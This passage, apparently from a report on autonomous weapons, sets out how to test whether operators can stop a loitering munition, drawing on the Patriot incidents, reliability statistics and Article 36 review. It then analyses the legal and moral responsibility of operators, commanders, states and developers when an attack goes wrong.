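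### Deciding what counts as the right action

The three kinds of failure apply to the munition over the road as follows.

| Failure | In the incidents | With the munition | What may help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not noticing | The Patriot crew did not realise that the "missile" was a Tornado | The operator does not see the ambulance | A clearer display, fewer weapons per operator, practice with false alarms |
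| Not acting | Carlson recognised the airliner but did not pass on his assessment | The operator sees the ambulance but assumes the software has allowed for it | Clear authority to stop an attack, and training in when to doubt the software |
| Wrongful intervention | The Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority to fire even in self-defence | The operator stops an attack on a vehicle about to shell a town | Trials in which the weapon is right |

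The last example from the incidents was a decision about a whole force rather than a single target. After the F/A-18 accident, Patriot units could fire only with specific permission from the Air Force. Hawley considers this impractical against ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for units to ask first. The restriction protected friendly aircraft. Iraq fired no more missiles, but if it had, the restriction could have led to deaths on the ground.

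Before the trials begin, testers have to decide what the operator should do in each scenario. They can start from the duty to cancel or suspend an attack, one of the duties that Bruun and colleagues list. A commander and a lawyer can apply it to each scenario and write down which commands would be acceptable. If an ambulance stops beside an idle troop carrier, they might accept suspending the attack, switching targets or aborting. If the troop carrier is instead about to fire on a crowded town, they might decide that the attack should continue.

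If the commander and the lawyer cannot agree on a scenario, it is a poor test of the operator, though it may be useful for training discussions. They should judge each scenario only on what the operator could have known at the time. Scoring the trials after their outcomes are known would risk the hindsight bias that Hawley saw in the Army board.

### Building realistic trials

In a simple trial, an alert operator supervises one munition and must abort the attack when an ambulance appears. Nearly everyone will pass. Harder trials reproduce the conditions that contributed to the accidents.

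| Condition | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic workload | The operator also answers the radio and watches other munitions | Whether the operator still notices the ambulance |
| Rare errors | The munition selects 49 correct targets and then a farm vehicle | Whether a long run of correct choices has made the operator careless |
| Jamming | Video arrives, but the munition does not receive the abort command | Whether the operator realises this and warns headquarters |
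| Misleading display | The picture freezes, or a track number moves to another vehicle | Whether the operator checks the information before relying on it |
| False agreement | Two stations repeat the same mistaken identification | Whether the operator asks where each report came from |
| Tired crew | The problem comes in the last hour of a night shift | Whether performance lasts for a whole shift |
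| Sound attack | A harmless truck passes well away from a lawful target | Whether the operator leaves the weapon alone |

DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, has reported that evaluating a whole Patriot battalion requires simulators that present realistic numbers and types of targets, including friendly aircraft. Tests of the munition need similarly realistic traffic. If the simulated road has only armoured vehicles and one ambulance, the ambulance will stand out far more than it would among tractors, buses and delivery vans.

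Rare errors are the hardest condition to reproduce. Suppose that the munition selects a wrong target in one in 50 engagements. To see how operators handle 59 wrong targets at that rate, testers need 59 × 50 = 2,950 engagements. If each takes ten minutes, that is about 490 hours. If testers put an error in every second trial to save time, operators would soon learn to expect errors and would appear much more vigilant than they are.

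One solution is to give each of 59 crews a single long shift of fifty engagements, which would take a little over eight hours. Each shift would contain one error on average, at an unpredictable time. Some shifts should contain none and others two, because crews might otherwise relax after catching one. The long shift also tests crews when they are tired. Few armies have 59 crews to spare for one weapon, so most will have to test each crew several times and accept weaker evidence.

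The crews also need proper training before the test. In 2006 the Army tested Patriot software that its developers had written partly to prevent accidents like those of 2003. Hawley, an evaluator in the test, found that the crews had attended their training but not reached the required standard. Simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft were still far too common. Because the crews were poorly prepared, testers could not tell whether the fault lay with the software or the training.

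Hawley also saw testers rewrite scenarios to avoid tasks the crews could not do. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, uses the term "hollow test" for an event that meets a testing requirement but from which nobody learns anything. Hawley adds in his later study that such accidents still occurred in tests of newer software, particularly when events departed from the script. Testers should therefore keep some scenarios secret from both the crews and their instructors.

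### Four things to measure

A useful test records whether operators detect the need to intervene, how long their intervention takes to have an effect, and which of their actions are correct or mistaken. In a hypothetical test, crews go through 100 trials in which someone should intervene and 400 in which no one should.

| Result in the 100 trials that needed intervention | Trials |
|---|---|
| The operator did not notice the problem | 10 |
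| The operator noticed but did nothing | 9 |
| The operator gave the wrong command | 6 |
| The operator gave the right command too late | 7 |
| The right command took effect in time | 68 |

The operators noticed 90% of the problems but prevented only 68% of the bad attacks. A sharper camera might help with the ten problems they missed but would do little for the nine operators who saw the problem and left it to the software. A faster link might help some of the seven late commands arrive in time. The six wrong commands might include pausing an attack on a farm vehicle when the operator should have cancelled it, which points to unclear buttons or poor training.

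Suppose the operators stopped 5% of the attacks (20 of 400) in the trials where the weapon was right. Without these trials, an operator who stopped every attack immediately would get a perfect score. Testers should report both rates and what the consequences of the mistakes would have been.

Time to effect should be measured from the moment the ambulance becomes recognisable to the moment the munition has turned far enough away. Stopping the clock when the operator presses the button leaves out the link delay and the time the munition takes to turn.

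Detection is harder to measure because testers cannot see what an operator has noticed. They can ask operators to mark anything unusual on the screen, but this may make the operators more attentive. Interviews afterwards help if testers compare the answers with a recording. Hawley warns against relying on questionnaires, since operators new to a system often "don't know what they don't know". For example, an operator who never saw an ambulance may report that the attack went well.

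### What a number of successful trials proves

If operators handle every trial correctly, the number of trials needed depends on how reliable the army wants them to be. If their true success rate were 95%, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.95 to the power of *n*, which is 5.1% for 58 trials and 4.8% for 59.

Operators who succeed 95% of the time or less would therefore complete 59 trials without a failure less than once in twenty attempts. Statisticians express this by saying that 59 successes support a reliability of at least 95% with 95% confidence. The reliability is the share of cases in which operators succeed. The confidence describes how well the test guards against passing operators who fall short. For a reliability of 99%, the same calculation gives 299 trials, because 0.99 to the power of 299 is just under 5%. The general formula for a test without failures is:

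*n* ≥ ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(reliability)

A test can also allow a few failures if it is longer. All the figures below are for 95% confidence.

| Reliability to support | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 trials | 46 trials | 61 trials |
| At least 95% | 59 trials | 93 trials | 124 trials |
| At least 99% | 299 trials | 473 trials | 628 trials |

Testers have to choose the column before they start. If they plan 59 trials, see a failure in the fortieth and only then extend the test to 93, they give poor operators a second chance to pass. Repeating the whole test until the operators pass is worse. Operators with a true reliability of 95% have a 4.8% chance of passing the 59-trial test once, but about a 39% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. An army should therefore keep a record of every test, including failed ones.

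Good operators can fail a test by chance. Even operators who succeed 99% of the time have only a 55% chance of getting through 59 trials without a failure. A test that allows one or two failures needs more trials but is less likely to reject good operators.

These numbers are valid only if the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect or predict the result of another. Repeated trials with the same crew often break this assumption. Suppose nine crews in ten always notice the ambulance and the tenth never does, so the true reliability across the force is 90%. If testers pick one crew and run 59 trials, there is a 90% chance they pick a good crew and see no failures. If they test 59 crews once each, the chance of seeing no failures is about 0.2%.

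The figures also apply only to the conditions tested. Suppose operators complete 59 trials in daylight, but the army flies 20% of its missions at night, when operators miss half of the problems. Even if they never fail by day, their reliability over all missions is only 90%. Running 20% of the trials at night would help, but that is only about twelve of the 59. Twelve successes in twelve night trials would support a reliability of just 78% at night, so an army that needs 95% at night must also run 59 night trials.

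Testers cannot run 59 trials for every combination of weather, traffic, jamming and fatigue. They can concentrate on the conditions that seem most likely to cause failures, and the army can restrict the weapon to the conditions tested. But an enemy will look for untested conditions. The success rate against jamming in a test may be a poor guide to the rate against an opponent who has studied the weapon.

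Testers need to count mistaken interventions separately from missed ones. If operators leave the weapon alone in all 59 trials where it is right, this supports the claim that they would do so in at least 95% of such cases. Those trials don't show whether operators would stop the weapon when it is wrong.

### How the results fit into the legal review

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, states that have joined the Protocol must review whether international law would prohibit using a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Khachatryan, in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability*, notes that countries outside the Protocol often carry out similar reviews.

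A review under Article 36 can consider the operators as well as the weapon, because the article also covers new methods of warfare and some weapons are lawful in a given setting only because somebody can stop them. If the munition's software cannot recognise an ambulance, the lawful use of the munition over a road with civilians may depend on the operator. The reviewer then needs evidence that operators do intervene, which the trials can provide.

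The approval should also state the conditions in which that evidence was gathered. For example, it might allow use over roads only with one operator for each munition, a link delay of no more than two seconds, and crews who have reached the standard of those in the trials. A commander who gives one operator ten munitions has gone beyond what the trials covered. A weapon with poor results might still be lawful over empty sea, and even when results are good, the commander still has to judge whether each attack is lawful.

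The GGE on LAWS covered some of this in its December 2025 draft, though UNODA also lists a later version from June 2026. The December draft said that states should review weapons legally before deploying them, test them with realistic simulations of their use, and train their operators. It also said that states should prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". The draft set no pass mark, so a state could meet the wording on testing with a few easy trials.

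### Testing again after a change

A legal review based on old trials may be wrong about new software. Khachatryan proposes recurring reviews and "red-team" exercises, in which testers look for ways to make the system fail. Retesting can take months. According to DOT&E, the Army's user test of a later Patriot software version began in May 2012 and ended in January 2013 with a second regression test, which checks whether changes have broken anything that worked before.

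The GGE's December draft called for a new review when a change has a significant impact on how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its expected effects. The phrase "expected effects" could cover changes to the operator's screen, and an army would be wise to read it that way. If a new layout puts the abort button in a submenu, or a new map symbol makes ambulances look like trucks, operators may miss problems that they used to catch.

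A software update that reduces errors can make operators less reliable at catching those that remain. Suppose, using invented figures, that an update cuts wrong selections from 2% of engagements to 0.2%. Because operators would see errors less often, they might become less watchful and miss 60% of them instead of 30%. Missed errors would still fall from 0.6% of engagements to 0.12%, so the update would be worth having. But trials run before the update would overstate how much protection the operator provides, and a commander who relied on them might send the munition somewhere too dangerous.

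After a small change, testers can start by repeating the scenarios that the change is most likely to affect and those that operators failed before. They should write new versions of these scenarios, since crews may remember the old ones. They can combine the old results with the new only if the change could not have affected the old results. If the update alters the display, the alarm or how the software chooses targets, the count towards 59 has to start again.

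Changes to the crews can matter as much as changes to the software. Hawley recounts that after the 1991 Gulf War, the Army reduced the experience and training of its Patriot crews even though the weapon was becoming more complex. A rule that required retesting only after software updates would not have covered that change.

In his 2007 review, Hawley describes an administrative reason why such problems persist. When a test revealed an equipment fault, the program manager, who was responsible for developing the weapon, had to produce a plan to fix it before the weapon could be released. When a test revealed inadequate training, the evaluator could tell the commands responsible but had no authority to demand a plan. Officials pressed Hawley's team to support the release of the 2006 software on the promise that somebody would fix the problems later. An army that relies on operators to stop bad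 attacks should hold back a weapon until its crews have passed their tests, just as it would if the radar were faulty.

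## Who is responsible after an intervention, or after none

Even a well-trained crew will sometimes fail to stop an attack that should not go ahead. Suppose the munition over the road strikes its target and kills the paramedics in the ambulance beside it. An operator was watching, a commander had sent the munition there, and engineers had written the software. Any of them may be held responsible for the deaths, and so may their state, but each kind of responsibility has its own test.

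### The four tests

A state is responsible if conduct that the law attributes to it breaches one of its international obligations. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) takes this test from articles that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but lawyers widely regard them as customary law. A soldier's conduct counts as the state's own, even if the soldier disobeys instructions. A private engineer's conduct counts only if the engineer acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopted the conduct as its own. A responsible state must make full reparation for the injury it caused.

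The articles do not require fault, though a particular obligation may, which leaves room for disagreement about malfunctions. The United States holds that accidental harm from a malfunction "is not a violation of IHL as such". Switzerland holds that states remain responsible for unlawful acts by their autonomous weapons, including those caused by malfunctions. The ban on making civilians "the object of attack" may cover only deliberate attacks, which would support the American view. But the duty to take feasible precautions also covers carelessness, so a state that skipped an obvious test could not use the resulting malfunction as an excuse.

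Individual criminal responsibility is narrower because prosecutors must prove that a particular person did something the law defines as a war crime, had the required state of mind, and took part in a way the law recognises, such as by committing, ordering or assisting the crime.

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish war crimes by their subordinates. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, military commanders are liable if they had effective control over the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

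This test is hard to apply if no subordinate committed a crime. A munition cannot form an intention or serve a sentence, although some scholars compare it to a subordinate. Prosecutors would have to charge the commander with a separate crime, such as launching an attack knowing that it would cause excessive harm. The commander may also lack the required knowledge. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which deals with cyber operations, argues that a system acting at machine speed may give a commander no warning before the harm occurs. This argument is less convincing after the first mistake, because a commander who hears that one munition has hit a farm vehicle has good reason to check the software before sending another.

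Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame, regardless of what a court could prove. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher Kate Devitt holds people responsible only if they were free to decide, could reasonably foresee the consequences and were capable of acting. If an operator saw that an attack would hit an ambulance but couldn't stop it because an officer had disabled the abort button, the operator was not capable of acting, so the blame belongs with the officer.

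### Intent, knowledge and failing to act

Criminal lawyers distinguish several states of mind. The table applies them to a hypothetical strike on a civilian bus, under the two main treaties that make attacks on civilians a crime.

| State of mind | Example | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | The commander wants to kill the passengers | Enough | Enough |
| Indirect intent | The commander has another aim but is practically certain that the software will attack the bus | Enough | Enough |
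| Recklessness | The commander knows that the software sometimes mistakes buses for troop carriers and takes an unjustified risk | Enough, according to the ICRC and international tribunals | Probably not enough |
| Negligence | The commander never reads the manual, which warns about this mistake | Not enough | Not enough |
| No fault | A defect that no reasonable test would have revealed sends the munition into the bus | Not enough | Not enough |

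Recklessness is the most important of these for autonomous weapons, because few soldiers will launch one intending to kill civilians. Many scholars think the Rome Statute excludes recklessness, since the treaty requires "intent and knowledge". Others argue that it may cover people who foresee a likely result and accept it, which lawyers call *dolus eventualis*. National law can go further than either treaty. Some states punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, while others leave carelessness to military discipline.

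Prosecutors usually have to infer what somebody knew. Bo and colleagues report a suggestion that legal reviews and weapons manuals could help with this, because using a weapon outside the approved conditions may show that the user knew of the risk. Soldiers can normally assume that the people who designed and tested the weapon did so in good faith. This assumption protects an operator who relies on the display, unless that operator has already seen it fail.

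Protocol I requires states to repress grave breaches, its most serious category of violation, that result from a failure to act when there was a duty to act. The duty to cancel an unlawful attack seems to qualify. But the negotiators of the Rome Statute could not agree on a general rule about failures to act, so it is unclear whether the International Criminal Court could convict an operator who recognised the bus and let the attack continue.

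Whether an operator is guilty of a war crime may therefore depend on how the weapon's controls are designed. At L3 on Sharkey's scale, an operator who knowingly approves a strike on a bus has acted, but at L4, where the attack needs no approval, an operator with the same knowledge and wishes may only have failed to act. Guilt should not depend on this difference in design, and states could prevent that by making it a crime under national law to knowingly let an unlawful attack continue.

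An unlawful result does not by itself prove a crime. The strike that killed the ambulance crew may have been lawful, because proportionality depends on what the attacker expected. If the expected harm was excessive, the attack was unlawful, but it was a crime under the Rome Statute only if that harm was "clearly" excessive and the attacker knew this. Failing to verify a target can breach Article 57 without being a war crime, though a court may treat the failure as evidence that the attacker meant to hit civilians.

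Under the Rome Statute, deliberately sending the munition at a civilian bus is a war crime even if it misses and harms no one. Under Protocol I, the act is a war crime only if it kills or injures someone.

### Six cases

The next table applies these tests to six invented cases. It shows what each party may have to answer for, depending on the evidence.

| Case | Operator | Commander | State | Developer | What must be proved |
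|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a new target, which was a farmer's truck | A crime if the operator knew the truck was civilian; otherwise perhaps careless checking | Approving the switch, or letting operators switch without checks | Failing to verify the target | Software that displayed a guess as a confirmed match | What the operator knew about this truck and could have checked |
| Wrongly vetoed an attack on a rocket launcher | Disobeying orders, at most | Unclear orders or poor training | Usually no breach of IHL | A false warning on the display | What the orders required, and whether the operator had reason to doubt the target |
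| Took over and fired at civilians | The attack, as with any manually operated weapon | Ordering the attack, or failing to prevent or punish a crime | The unlawful attack | A delayed or misleading picture | Who controlled the trigger, and what that person saw and intended |
| Noticed a civilian bus and did nothing | Possibly a crime by omission | Forbidding operators to intervene, or ignoring earlier cases | Failing to cancel the attack | An abort control that was hard to find | That the operator recognised the bus and had the authority, the time and a working command |
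| Did not notice the bus | Carelessness, if an attentive operator would have seen it | Giving one operator too many weapons | Failing to take feasible precautions | A poor display or alarm | What was visible, for how long, and what else the operator had to do |
| Pressed abort, but the command failed | Normally nothing | Relying on a link that often failed | Poor precautions; states disagree about pure malfunctions | A defect that the developer hid or should have found | When the operator pressed abort, why the command failed, and who knew about the weakness |

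When an operator chooses a new target or takes over the weapon, it is easier to establish who made the decision, but prosecutors still have to prove intent. An operator who fires manually at a farmer's truck, honestly but mistakenly believing that it carries rockets, may have been careless but did not attack a farmer on purpose.

People can die if an operator wrongly vetoes an attack on a launcher and it then shells a town. The operator has still not committed a war crime, because IHL does not require anyone to attack the launcher. An army may discipline an operator for disobeying a lawful order, but it should do so sparingly. Devitt warns that operators who cannot keep up with a system may avoid intervening to escape blame, even when things seem to be going badly. Punishing every mistaken veto would make them more reluctant to intervene.

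An operator who pressed abort in time did what Article 57 requires, even if the command failed. Investigators should then ask why it failed and who could have foreseen the failure, such as a commander who knew that the enemy was jamming the link.

Developers are harder to prosecute. Under the Rome Statute, people are liable for assisting a war crime only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An engineer who hid a fault to win a contract would probably not meet that test. Prosecutors must also link the engineer's work to an armed conflict, which is difficult if the work ended years before the war began. National laws on fraud or defective products may be more useful.

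### Whether an override closes the responsibility gap

Philosophers call harm that nobody can fairly be blamed for a "responsibility gap". *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) traces the term to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that some machines act in ways their manufacturers cannot foresee, so society must either ban them or accept that nobody is responsible for what they do. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises the worry that neither a human nor the machine may be responsible when an autonomous weapon kills someone.

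An override can close the responsibility gap by giving a person the chance to prevent the harm, but whether it does depends on the time and information that person has. In the earlier calculation, the operator could stop the attack if the ambulance appeared when the munition was 1,500 metres from its target, but not if it appeared at 600 metres. Although the operator had the same abort button in both cases, they would deserve blame for not stopping the attack only in the first.

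*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's account of four responsibility gaps. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain what happened (which they split into a moral and a public gap), or nobody in a position to prevent the harm. An override mainly helps with prevention, and does not help anyone explain why, for example, the software mistook a bus for a troop carrier.

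It can also lead people to blame the wrong person. Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame for a failure of the whole system, despite having had little real control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Devitt calls a soldier in this position a "cooked apple", as opposed to a "bad apple" who knowingly breaks the rules. The Army board's proposal to reprimand a Patriot officer after the F/A-18 shootdown may be an example, since the Army had trained its crews to trust the system.

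If the operator was never really in control, the people who sent the weapon may still be responsible. They knew, or should have found out, that nobody could stop it in time, and they could have chosen another weapon, set tighter limits or waited. Jensen and McFarland disagree about whether the law requires human control, but both would hold these people to account. Bo and colleagues add that if a weapon's design prevents its users from foreseeing its effects, it is doubtful whether fielding it was lawful.

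This reply is convincing about moral and state responsibility, but less so about criminal responsibility. Bad planning is usually negligence, which neither treaty treats as a war crime. The planning may also have involved dozens of people, each making a small, fairly reasonable decision. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* describes a partial remedy, a table that links each of the system's actions to particular engineers, operators, commanders and organisations. The table would be most useful if the army drew it up before the attack, because nobody would yet have a reason to avoid being listed.

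Civilians sometimes die even when everyone has taken reasonable care. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) describes Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts", which would hold states responsible for harm caused by autonomous weapons. The reason is that there may be no individual who had the intent that a crime requires. A state could then owe the ambulance crew's families compensation even if nobody could be punished. This seems fairer than looking for someone to blame among people who did their jobs properly.

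### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure how much an operator contributes to what an automated system does. For a weapon whose operator has the final say, their formula is:

*human share* = H(Z | Y) ÷ H(Z)

Here Z is the outcome (attack or no attack) and Y is the software's classification of the object. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the classification is known. The model attributes this remaining uncertainty to the operator.

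Suppose, using invented figures, that the software labels 50 of 100 vehicles as targets and the other 50 as harmless.

| What the operator does | Attacks on the 50 "targets" | Attacks on the 50 "harmless" vehicles | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the software | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Overrules it once in every 50 cases | 49 | 1 | 14% |
| Overrules it once in every 10 cases | 45 | 5 | 47% |
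| Decides without regard to the software | 25 | 25 | 100% |

In the third row, half of the vehicles are attacked, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Someone who knows the label can guess the outcome correctly 90% of the time, so the remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The human share is therefore 47%, even though the operator overruled the software in only ten of the 100 cases.

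Douer and Meyer apply the model to a hypothetical weapon with a rational operator who knows how good the software is. The human share falls below 20% when the software is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero when the software is more than three times as good. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports experiments in which the model helped to predict both what people contributed and how responsible they felt. These results support Elish's concern, because an operator can have an important formal role but very little influence.

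However, the model would be a poor legal test because it measures influence, while criminal law also depends on what the person knew and intended. An operator who decided every case by tossing a coin would have a share of 100%. One who let every recommendation through without looking at the screen would have a share of 0%, so a court that accepted a low share as a defence would reward inattention.

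The measure also averages over many decisions, but a court has to judge a single one. An operator with an average share of 14% may have had complete control over the attack that killed the ambulance crew. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) extends the model to past events, but presents the result as an additional tool for investigators. It leaves for future work the question of how to account for the time available for a decision.

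Because the original model ignores time, it can also give the same share of responsibility to an operator who must approve each attack and one who can only stop it, although a moment's distraction is far more dangerous with the second. The model is more useful to designers, who can use it to identify operators who would have a formal role but almost no effect.

### Recording decisions before deployment

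An operator who has little influence during an attack relies on someone else to have made the important decisions properly beforehand. Devitt proposes that commanders record those decisions in an "advance control directive". It is based on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves.

The commander would first work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They could slow down events that happen too fast for people to follow and speed up long, uneventful missions. The commander would then sign a directive for the period when nobody can intervene. According to *Meaningful Human Command*, it should cover:

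- the weapon's capabilities and the conditions in which it may operate;
- the authorised missions and their limits;
- the legal obligations and the commander's goals and attitude to risk;
- which functions the manufacturer answers for and which the commander does;
- safety procedures and the recovery of damaged weapons;
- the records that the weapon must keep for a later review.

The directive for the munition over the road might state that the software cannot recognise ambulances, so the munition must not begin a dive without a working link. If the commander sent the munition out under jamming with instructions to attack anyway, the directive would be strong evidence that the commander knew of the risk. If the commander followed the directive and an unforeseeable fault caused the strike, the directive would be evidence that the commander took care.

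Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that advance care directives in medicine have failed to improve important outcomes, partly because patients' conditions change quickly and in ways nobody discussed. Wars are at least as unpredictable, which is a reason for caution about similar agreements for weapons. She answers that designers can restrict a weapon to a few functions, and that a weapon will not change its mind about the agreement. That answer works better for a torpedo sent to disable a particular ship than for a munition over a road where anyone may stop.

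A commander's responsibility under a directive also depends on what the commander knew when signing it. Devitt compares this to a patient's informed consent. If the manufacturer or the commander's staff withheld bad test results, the commander could not properly take responsibility for the decision, and those who withheld the results should be held responsible for it. A signed directive does not release the operator from the duty to cancel an attack that has become unlawful.

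### The records an inquiry needs

The directive shows what people decided beforehand. To establish what happened during the attack, investigators also need:

- what the operator's screen showed, including warnings and the age of the picture;
- the sensor data that the software used, and the software version;
- every command, with the sender, the times of sending and receipt, and the weapon's response;
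- the active mode and mission limits, and every change to them;
- who had the authority to fire, stop the attack or change targets at each moment;
- the orders, training records, test results and reports of earlier faults.

Bo and colleagues expect that digital logs and audits could make it easier to trace decisions to particular people, although opaque AI may make the software's choices harder to explain. *Meaningful Human Command* reports that Australia already requires an auditable trail of decisions. But the GGE's adopted report no longer mentions traceability.

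The recorded times have to come from synchronised clocks, because an error of a few seconds could shift the blame from the link to the operator. Suppose, using invented figures, that the operator's console records an abort command at 14:03:07, the munition records its arrival at 14:03:12, and impact follows at 14:03:14. The munition needs four seconds to turn away, and the link should take no more than two. If the clocks agree, the operator pressed abort seven seconds before impact, which should have been enough, and a slow link caused the failure. But if the console's clock was four seconds behind, the operator really pressed abort at 14:03:11. The link then took only one second, and the munition could not have turned away in time even if the command had arrived instantly.

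The screen recording should show exactly what the operator saw. A sharp image recovered later from the munition's camera may make an ambulance obvious when the operator had only a blurred, delayed picture. Judging the operator by the sharp image would be unfair, and it would hide a display fault that might cause another accident.

The explosion will usually destroy any log aboard the munition, so the munition has to transmit its data during the flight. If the enemy jams the link, there may be no record of the last seconds, which investigators need most. A commander who sets a weapon to continue without a link therefore also accepts that nobody may be able to establish why it struck. Any data that arrive should also go to someone outside the unit, because the people who control the only copy may be the ones under investigation.
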